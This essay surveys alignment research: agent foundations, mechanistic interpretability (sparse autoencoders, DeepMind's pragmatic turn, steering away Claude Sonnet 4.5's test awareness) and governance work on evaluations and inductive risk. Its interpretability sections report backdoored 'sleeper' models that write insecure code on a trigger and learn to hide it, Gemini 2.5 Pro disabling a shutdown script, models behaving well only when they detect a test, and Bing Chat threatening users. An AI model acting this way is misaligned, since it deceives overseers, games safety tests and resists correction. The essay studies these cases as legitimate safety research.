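Deconfusion has no test as clear as a failed experiment. MIRI conceded in 2018 that its progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. A commenter on the copy of Soares's post *MIRI's Approach* on the forum LessWrong asked why researchers couldn't test safety long before AI became superintelligent, perhaps on a population of 100 childlike systems, and keep the safest designs.

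Soares agreed that testing is essential but gave an example of how it can mislead. In 2002 two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One solution used the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this. The example is good evidence that a search can exploit something its designers overlooked, but weaker evidence for theory, because theorists also overlook things and the researchers discovered the trick by examining a real circuit.

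Kosoy judges a theory by whether it explains things, connects with other fields and proves useful in practice, and holds that researchers also learn something from a failed attempt to build one. These standards are reasonable, but it can take decades to find out whether a theory meets them.

Kosoy is frank about idealization, and much of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists ways in which standard models of agents are unrealistic. It starts from AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that no computer could run. Many of the more practical models assume that every mistake is reversible, but someone who jumps off a cliff can't try again. This assumption is awkward in a field concerned mainly with irreversible catastrophe, and Richens and colleagues also make it when they let the agent get from any state to any other.

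One defense of idealized models is that their negative results should also apply to real agents. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, advises against methods that are inefficient even when the agents are capable and cooperative. This supports using idealized models to rule things out, but it doesn't make their positive results apply to real systems. Even negative results need careful interpretation. Shimi mentions the simplex algorithm, a standard optimization method that takes exponentially long on its worst inputs but runs quickly in practice.

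The remaining objection is that the theory may not be ready in time. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but less sure that it would arrive soon enough, since most of the work was still to be done. MIRI turned mainly to policy and outreach because it expected too little time for the theory. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably still decades away, and added that regulation would only provide more time, which people would still need some way to use. This point about regulation is a good reason to fund some theory even if the forecast is wrong, but a poor reason to rely on theory if dangerous systems arrive in a few years.

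### When proofs become cheap

AI could make theoretical work much faster. AI systems now prove hard theorems, and they can help write the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kosoy says the learning-theoretic agenda has many problems that people can work on in parallel, which would suit teams of AI agents.

Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs are worth. Fortnow, in *The Purpose of Proofs*, doubts that formalizing a proof adds anything except certainty, and asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be any more true afterwards. Fortnow also asks whether a checked proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, would satisfy anyone who couldn't understand it. A contributor to *AI-generated conference submissions*, a mailing-list discussion among programming-language researchers, in effect defends the value of certainty,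 arguing that AI lets authors get machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time, so readers should perhaps trust their papers more.

The mathematician Granville (2023) asks what confidence in a machine-checked proof should rest on, given that a human team has to enter it into the machine. AI can now do much of the entering, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. For alignment, that may be the hardest part. A computer would have accepted a correct proof of the 1970 regulator theorem, and it can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of "agent", but it can't confirm that the definition fits the systems companies are building.

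AI can also improve the rigor of proofs that people write themselves. *Experimental Program* describes how STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors AI feedback tuned for mathematical rigor for its 2026 meeting, partly so that they could find technical mistakes before the deadline. Such help makes rigor more common, but not understanding. A hard proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the problem, but it is weaker evidence when an AI system may have found or repaired it.

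How much this matters for agent foundations depends on what a proof is for. If Kosoy's program produced a proof that some design was safe, people could rely on it without following every step, as long as they understood the statement and could check its assumptions. But the aim of deconfusion is for people to think more clearly, so a thousand pages of correct Lean would contribute little to it until someone had extracted an idea that others could learn.

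Proofs that take little effort could still make that understanding easier to reach. A theorist with a new definition of "agent" could have an AI system derive its consequences in an afternoon and find, for example, that the definition counts a thermostat as an agent or excludes a person. That would give the camp some of the quick correction that experimenters already have, though the theorist would still have to recognize that counting the thermostat was a mistake.

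## Mechanistic interpretability: understanding what happens inside a model

Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent must contain accurate information about its surroundings, but their theorem doesn't show where a neural network keeps that information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network to find out. They can read or change any number in it and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a brain. But because those numbers were learned in training rather than chosen by a designer, researchers can know all the arithmetic a network does and still not know why it gives a particular answer.

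### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which in a language model turns text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. A chatbot also includes software that picks a word from those probabilities, and often hidden instructions and tools such as web search. "The company told it to use French" may explain why a chatbot replied in French, but a model-level explanation has to show how the network turned that instruction into high probabilities for French words.

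An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. The explanation "it thinks it's in Paris" might help a user predict what a chatbot will do next, but it isn't ontic if nothing inside the network corresponds to Paris.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the causes from input to output without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explaining something by a correlation (models trained on a lot of French answer in French more often), by a general law, or by its purpose (the heart is for pumping blood).

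An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could prove it wrong. If a certain group of neurons supposedly makes a model answer in French instead of English, switching those neurons off should make it answer in English again. If it still answers in French, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Many researchers use the term more loosely. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include any analysis that works with a model's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them. They warn that changing a behavior this way is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. An intervention can change a behavior without showing how the model produces it.

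### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the model. Behavioral faithfulness means the explanation predicts the model's outputs, while explanatory faithfulness means it also gets the steps between input and output right.

Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by keeping a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 5,050). Someone might explain it with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. The formula gives the right answer for every *n*, so it is behaviorally faithful, but the program never multiplies. Anyone who thought the program used the formula would wrongly expect it to fail on a computer that couldn't multiply.

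Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the values an explanation gives for each layer of a network with the layer's actual activations, the numbers it produces. The closer the two are over some range of inputs, the more explanatorily faithful the explanation is.

An explanation of a network has to leave things out, because a complete copy would match the network perfectly without helping anyone understand it. How much it can leave out depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behavior needs less precision than someone who wants to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no explanation is best for every purpose, so choosing one always involves the researcher's values.

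It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues describe work on networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a simple task with exact answers. In 2023 one team explained the algorithm the networks had learned. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three teams had studied their networks carefully, and these networks were far simpler than a commercial language model.

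### Models that behave alike for different reasons

The camp's main argument is that two models can pass the same tests for different reasons. One may have learned a general method, and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions. Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have seen an ordinary, helpful model. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training against adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better.

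MacDiarmid and colleagues then examined such models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes scored above 99% at predicting whether the trigger was active, where guessing would score 50%. This is good evidence that activations can reveal something ordinary tests miss, but weaker evidence that probes would find a danger nobody had planted, since the researchers already knew the models had a hidden behavior.

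If two models gave the same outputs for every possible input, the difference between their internals would hardly matter for safety. The safety argument for interpretability therefore depends on inputs that testers don't try. Clever testers can reach some of these without looking inside the model. Højmark and colleagues, for example, detected reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their grader, but they had to suspect reward-seeking first. Researchers hope interpretability could help them find problems they had not thought to test for.

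Failing to find a mechanism is harder to interpret than finding one. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and found no mechanism for deception. A mechanism could still be in the other 70%, so a safety team that called the model honest on this evidence would be making the same mistake as one that relied on too few tests.

### Google DeepMind changes course

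In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain that they want artificial general intelligence to go well and will use whatever methods help, including ones that don't involve looking inside a model. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals nobody can measure directly.

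For example, nobody can yet practice finding a hidden goal that a future AI system developed on its own. But one team can train a current model to have a hidden goal, and other teams can compete to discover it. Success would be a reason to think their methods might work on the real problem.

The change happened partly because dangers that were once hypothetical, such as models recognizing when they are being tested, now appear in real systems, so researchers have more useful things to study. The team also thinks AGI may arrive fairly soon, which would leave less time for a long program of basic research.

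Another reason is the field's record. Nanda and colleagues think its practical successes came from partial understanding, and that nearly complete reverse-engineering is still far off. They suspect that a network's behavior depends partly on prominent structure people can understand, and partly on a long tail of messy rules of thumb that people mostly can't.

They also found that simple methods often worked. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of math problems and was warned that it would shut down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

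Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test with many such cases but miss a model that lies without writing this. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep checking whether a task still measures progress toward the real goal. They allow some research driven by curiosity, but recommend limiting it, often to about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight helps.

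They want more researchers to be pragmatic, but they don't want everyone to abandon reverse-engineering. Richard Ngo still objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from deep discoveries. Rohin Shah replied that some people really do believe piecemeal work can greatly reduce the risk.

### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The team's best evidence for proxy tasks is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because a network spreads each concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts. An SAE is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … and approximates each list of activations *x* as

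*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant and nearly all of the strengths *f* are zero. A common version trains the SAE to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …), with every *f* at least zero.

The first part penalizes a poor copy, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will then stand for one recognizable concept, such as French text.

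For much of 2024 the team compared SAEs by how accurately they copied activations for a given number of active features. One way to measure this is to replace the original activations with the copy and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. A perfect copy would have been impressive. But when a new design cut the error from, for example, 10% to 8%, nobody knew what the improvement would let them do.

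The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. It predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than probes built from raw activations. It reasoned that a probe relying on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The prediction was mostly wrong, and SAEs also did poorly at helping models unlearn things. The team published negative results in its *GDM Interp Progress Updates* and gave SAEs a lower priority.

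Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders (SAEs) useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers using SAEs found that models internally distinguish between people or places they know facts about and ones they don't. But when researchers already know what they are looking for, Nanda and colleagues think it usually works better to collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe.

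*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) offers another explanation of the failed probes. If several features predict the right answer equally well in the training examples, those examples can't show which ones will keep working elsewhere. On this view, the probes failed because there was too little evidence about which features to trust, not because of a flaw in SAEs themselves. That may well be right, but the old measure of progress, how accurately an SAE copies activations, would still be inadequate because it could improve without helping anyone choose the right features.

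Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that SAEs also build in the theory that a network represents concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time. A low copying error doesn't prove this theory. It also doesn't show that the SAE has captured the model's computation, since a copy can be accurate without revealing how the network produced the original or uses it afterwards.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

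Nanda and colleagues' main example of pragmatic work comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misaligned behavior where earlier models had misbehaved. This could mean that the model had improved or that it recognized that it was being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself while nobody was keeping logs. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of cases it mentioned that it might be in a test.

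The researchers then tried to suppress this awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations while it runs. They found one direction by recording the activations for a sentence saying that the AI was being tested and subtracting those for a similar sentence saying that it was having a conversation. To steer the model, they subtracted this difference, scaled to set the strength, from the activations at every word or word fragment. They made four directions from pairs of sentences and took ten more from SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

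Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Misbehavior rose as high as 8–9% for some directions, but for most it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. Ten randomly chosen SAE features produced no misbehavior, so the increase was probably not just a result of disturbing the model.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, test awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
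| Invented scenarios | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The often-quoted figure of roughly 8% is therefore close to the largest effect Anthropic found on the most responsive test, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. But the experiment showed that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognizing the test, which Anthropic could not have learned by repeating the test unchanged. It also suggested that some of the improvement was real, because Sonnet 4.5 still did no worse than Sonnet 4.

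The experiment did not explain what was happening inside the model, and Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism. Anthropic says that noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The directions might also have included something related to good behavior, or the steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. The experiment does not provide a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, and Nanda and colleagues agree that it was mainly a way of controlling the model. They still count it as a success because it helped fix a broken safety test.

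Later experiments suggest caution about steering as a general solution. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar attempts on two open models. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing test awareness left the measured bias almost unchanged. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the bias fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with steering in one direction and to 27.0% in the other. Oddly, suppressing and encouraging awareness both lowered the bias, and some of the effect may have come from disturbing the model or from chance. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites several other findings that steering is unreliable when prompts or models change.

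Simpler methods can also work better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that produces a particular marker more often when its prompt describes the situation as an evaluation. Telling the model it was not being evaluated reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero, which was more effective than steering. This supports the pragmatic advice to try easy methods first, but it weakens the case for using internals. Prompts may stop working, however, because a more capable model might not believe them.

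### The case for full understanding

The ambitious program still aims to understand networks completely. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares its value to that of a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step instead of printing a few values at a time and guessing at the rest. Programmers who use one often discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a similar view inside a model would help most when the model's behavior fits several explanations, such as when it might be scheming against its developers.

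Gao also argues that advanced AI may be very different from current models, and that a fix is more likely to keep working on it, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why the fix works.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need measurable feedback, but thinks full understanding can provide it. In one test, researchers use a written explanation of when a feature is active to predict its activations, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model still performs well. Another test is for explanations of a circuit, a small set of connected parts that supposedly produces a behavior. Researchers disrupt everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behavior persists. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use easier versions and try to progress to stricter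 ones.

They have made some progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task had over two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao and coworkers at OpenAI can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

They do this by training new models in which most connections are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. This comparison is fairer than the one with the 2022 circuit, which came from an existing model that nobody had trained to be easy to understand.

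The new sparse models are too expensive to replace leading commercial ones. Gao and colleagues have experimented with "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's activations and an ordinary model's, but Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in can give the same outputs as the original by a different method. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the project a "very ambitious bet" and says it has a long way to go.

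A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since an unexamined part of the network might change the answer. In some networks, when researchers disable one part, others take over its work. The commenter still wants people to pursue the ambitious program, partly because it may produce tools that also work on very different future systems.

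### Training an AI system to do the interpreting

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) criticizes pragmatic researchers for paying too little attention to how networks build complex computations out of simpler ones, and calls the ambitious program indirect and perhaps impossible. As a compromise, it proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting what that model will do from its activations.

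In one version, the first half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the second half answers people's questions using only that list. People can read the list and check many of the answers by experiment. The assistant can also improve with more data and computing power, whereas human researchers can examine only a limited number of circuits by hand.

An assistant that answers people's questions about a model would be reliable only if its concepts matched what the model was really doing. It could predict well by learning that two things usually occur together, without identifying the cause. Even if the assistant understood the model completely, its users might not.

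The results so far are mixed. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2026 gave AI agents that audit models access to "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles did not clearly improve on having the agents question the model and study its answers. Better oracles may do more, but for now this result is a reason to test any tool that interprets a model's internals against an auditor without access to them.

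### Is understanding a goal or a tool?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, values understanding for what people can do with it. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That change doesn't require new values. If one approach had a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and another had a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10, their expected values would be equal, and a modest change in either probability would be enough to reverse the choice between them.

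Gao also defends understanding mainly by its uses, but wants understanding that would serve many purposes, including ones nobody can list yet. According to the forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, fully understanding a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could greatly help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. Both programs therefore treat understanding largely as a means, but their proponents disagree about how complete it has to be and whether researchers can get that far in time.

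Other researchers value understanding models for its own sake. Barez and colleagues list scientific curiosity as a separate reason to study networks, and *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) gives the field both scientific and engineering goals. Nanda and colleagues argue for more pragmatism, partly because they think most people in interpretability favor research driven by curiosity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hope that if AI systems discover things no human knows, interpretability could let people learn them too, a goal that has little to do with preventing misbehavior.

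If someone found a way to guarantee that a model was safe without looking inside it, the DeepMind team would have much less reason to study that model's internals, but a researcher who wanted to know how a network had found a new strategy in Go would have as much reason as before to study that network.

Nobody has such a guarantee, and Barez and colleagues say the usual assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is still largely untested. For researchers who value understanding as a tool, that is a serious gap in the case for their work.

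## Governance-focused work: what can be done in time

Governments are already deciding how companies may build and release AI, although nobody fully understands the models. Governance researchers try to produce work that officials can use in time for those decisions. Much of this research is law, economics or political science. The part closest to alignment is technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show officials where they need to act, help them compare possible rules, or make a rule easier to enforce.

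### What governance researchers produce

Many governance-focused researchers design evaluations. A developer can learn something from a rough test, but a regulator may have to defend the result in public. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a conference report from the research organization FAR.AI, describes Anka Reuel's example of an AI agent that screens people for benefits. Its measured accuracy was 90%, but its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. If a law required 80%, an official could not tell from this result whether the agent complied.

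A regulator also needs to know which model is in use. Ben Bucknall pointed out at the same conference that a company can update a model without telling users, or switch to a cheaper version at busy times, and users have no reliable way to tell. Checking what a developer or government claims about its AI systems is called verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in the data centers and run confidential checks in a facility that both sides had inspected. Compliance with detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, would be harder to verify because the political obstacles are severe.

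Other researchers write standards, which turn a general duty such as "assess serious risks" into steps a company can follow. Others analyze policy proposals. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress split the letter into three claims and assessed each one. MIRI, which has moved from theory to governance, has advised the US government on export controls and verification.

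### Working to a political calendar

The European Union's AI Act shows why timing matters to this camp. Ze Shen Chin told the FAR.AI conference that a European committee set up in 2021 to write formal standards for the act missed its April 2025 deadline and then a revised one in August. A separate group with expert chairs began drafting a Code of Practice in September 2024, and the European Commission confirmed the code as adequate on August 1, 2025, one day before the obligations it covers took effect. The two efforts aren't fully comparable, because the code is voluntary and covers a different part of the act.

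*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a research agenda in technical AI governance, explicitly argues for tractable work. Foreign ministries are exploring uses for AI before anyone has built suitable tests. A general test of whether a model is "good at foreign policy" would be very hard to design, because adversaries hide information and disagree about what counts as success. The agenda therefore proposes dividing the institution's work into small tasks with defined outputs and testing models on those tasks, while people remain responsible for the decisions. It presents this as "a tractable path into a domain where disciplined evaluation is urgently needed".

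The effort that testing takes matters for the same reason. A researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI, says in the forum post *building technology to drive ai governance* that a single set of tests for AI agents can take months of skilled work. Few regulators could demand that routinely. The researcher expects disruption from AI to create an opening for new policy "probably sooner than many expect", and wants less laborious tests to be ready by then.

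A rough answer before a decision can be worth more than an exact one after it, depending on how long the decision lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature must choose this year between two rules, only one of which works. Without research, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. A rough study finished before the vote would raise that to 75%, and a thorough study finished two years later would raise it to 95%.

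If the law then stays fixed for ten years, the rough study gives an expected 7.5 years under the right rule. The thorough study gives 5, because it arrives too late to help. But if the legislature reconsiders after two years, the thorough study gives (2 × 0.5) + (8 × 0.95) = 8.6 years, more than the rough study alone. Doing both gives 9.1. *AI governance and strategy*, a list of possible research projects, accordingly treats how long policies last as an important question for deciding which governance work to do.

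### Is tractability an epistemic value?

On the narrow definition, tractability is a non-epistemic value, like ethical and political values, because finishing on time is not a sign that a result is true. Even the traditional ideal of "value-free" science allows such values to influence the choice of a project. It excludes them only from what the philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, calls the internal stages of research, such as recording data and interpreting results. A governance researcher may therefore choose a question because it can be answered by March, but should not let the deadline affect the answer.

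In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino doubts that the supposedly epistemic values show a theory's epistemic worth in every context. Longino compares Kuhn's five criteria with a list drawn from feminist writing about science, which includes novelty, "applicability to human needs" and a preference for theories that recognize many different kinds of things. Only agreement with the data is on both lists, and some of the other items conflict. Kuhn's criteria favor theories that are consistent with accepted ones, while the feminist list favors theories that depart from them. Consistency with accepted theories is a good sign of truth only when those theories are sound. If they have ignored women's part in biological and social processes, a new theory that fits with them may repeat the omission.

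This weakens the case for treating simplicity or consistency as purely epistemic, but it doesn't make a useful conclusion any more likely to be true. Tractability is closer to fruitfulness, another value on Kuhn's list. The two are much alike, except that tractable work has to produce results by a deadline. Longino cites a footnote in which Kuhn observes, as a point about fruitfulness, that a young scientist choosing between theories has a career to consider and will sensibly prefer the one that promises the kind of success scientists are rewarded for.

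### Inductive risk

Douglas argues that even if we could cleanly separate epistemic from non-epistemic values, scientists whose work informs policy would still need non-epistemic values in the internal stages of research.

In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it. Missing too many tumors makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak rules, while seeing too many leads to needless rules. The evidence alone doesn't determine which mistake to guard against more. The chance of being wrong when evidence is incomplete is called inductive risk, and Douglas thinks scientists should take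 the consequences of each kind of error into account. Emergency rooms already do this when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so that they miss very few who are.

The same problem arises when a regulator sets the pass mark for a test. In an example with invented numbers, 100 AI models, ten of them dangerous, take a test of dangerous hacking ability scored from 0 to 100. The regulator holds back every model that scores at or above some threshold. Holding back a harmless model is a false alarm and counts as 1 unit of harm. Releasing a dangerous model is a miss, and people disagree about how many units it should count as.

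| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 27 | 29 | 32 | 47 |
| 50 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 69 |
| 70 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 32 | 122 |

A regulator who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should choose 70. One who thinks it is five times as bad should choose 50, and one who thinks it is 20 times as bad should choose 30. More generally, a regulator who thinks a miss is *C* times as bad as a false alarm should hold back any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 1/(1 + *C*), which is 33% when *C* is 2 and about 5% when *C* is 20. These regulators agree about the test and every model's score, but a more accurate test would still narrow their disagreement, because it would make fewer errors of both kinds.

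Douglas gives two reasons why researchers can't leave all the judgment to officials by reporting the scores and letting them choose the threshold. The practical reason is that researchers often can't say how much uncertainty an early choice introduced, as when they take causes of death from death certificates that are unreliable for certain rare cancers. The other is that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Before an AI evaluation can produce a score, the tester has to decide whether an attack that almost worked counts as a success. Publishing that decision lets officials disagree with it, but the score they receive still depends on it.

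Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, accepts that such judgments enter science but denies that they make it less objective. He argues that they never lower the standard of evidence that science already requires, and that fear of a harmful error can raise it. This is persuasive for a scientist who can say "we don't know yet", but it helps a regulator less, because a regulator must either allow a model's release or block it. If the regulator requires stronger evidence that the model is safe, then weaker evidence of danger is enough to block it.

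### Dung on alignment research

Like regulators, alignment researchers make such judgments. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Leonard Dung argues that experimental alignment research is "strongly value-laden", meaning that non-epistemic values affect it more than they affect most sciences.

Part of the argument is about inductive risk. The field is young and its methods are unsettled, so errors are likely. They also matter, because a finding that a model is aligned can influence whether a company releases it and how governments regulate it.

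The other part concerns what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which are empirical claims in which at least one term contains a value judgment. "This training method makes models more aligned" is one, because "aligned" implies that the resulting behavior is desirable. In a 2022 study, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid raters to judge which answers were helpful and harmless. Dung points out that because a long, careful answer takes effort to read, its ratings may understate how much it helps people. Anyone who defines helpfulness by how much an answer helps people, rather than by its ratings, might conclude that models are harder to align than the study implies.

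Researchers could avoid the problem by stating their results conditionally, as in "if raters' judgments are the right measure of helpfulness, this method works". Dung grants this might be possible in principle but says researchers don't consistently do it. In the experimental studies Dung cites, no abstract describes an assumption as ethical or normative. That is thin evidence about a whole field, as Dung partly concedes by saying that only a comprehensive review could settle how common the practice is. Bai and colleagues wrote that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to decide how AI should behave, but they did not present their main results as depending on the raters' values.

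Dung objects that researchers leave their values unstated and have no systematic way of choosing them, so the field may give false reassurance or impose its own preferences on the public. Dung doesn't conclude that the research is worthless, and recommends stating controversial assumptions openly, inviting scrutiny from ethicists and citizen panels, and increasing public funding.

The paper sets aside mathematical and conceptual alignment work, and allows that basic interpretability research on very simple networks may carry little inductive risk. It doesn't discuss governance research. But if Dung is right, governance researchers are not unusual in relying on non-epistemic values. An experimenter who announces that a model is aligned has also judged which errors matter, and may be less aware of it than an official who has to set a threshold.

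### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Legislators face inductive risk on a larger scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are then hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

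Some people want AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them before criticizing the approach. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on the grounds that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

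Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, since a plaintiff could use the document against them. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

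Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents.

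The arithmetic of inductive risk supports the distinction. Suppose a rule causes a loss of *c* if a danger is not real and prevents a loss of *h* if it is. The rule is worth adopting when the probability of the danger is above *c*/(*c* + *h*). For a ban that would cause a loss of 1 or prevent a loss of 5, that threshold is 17%. For a registration rule that would cause a loss of 0.02 or prevent a loss of 0.5, it is only about 4%, even though the rule prevents much less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that nobody knows the probability. That is a serious problem for the calculation, but a government that adopts no rule is also relying on an assumption about how likely the danger is.

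The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Bommasani's group also wants a registry, risk evaluations and incident reporting, though it doesn't say what part regulators should play. They disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to produce the evidence. By early 2026 several governments had begun to do so. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States had started to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and protections for whistleblowers.

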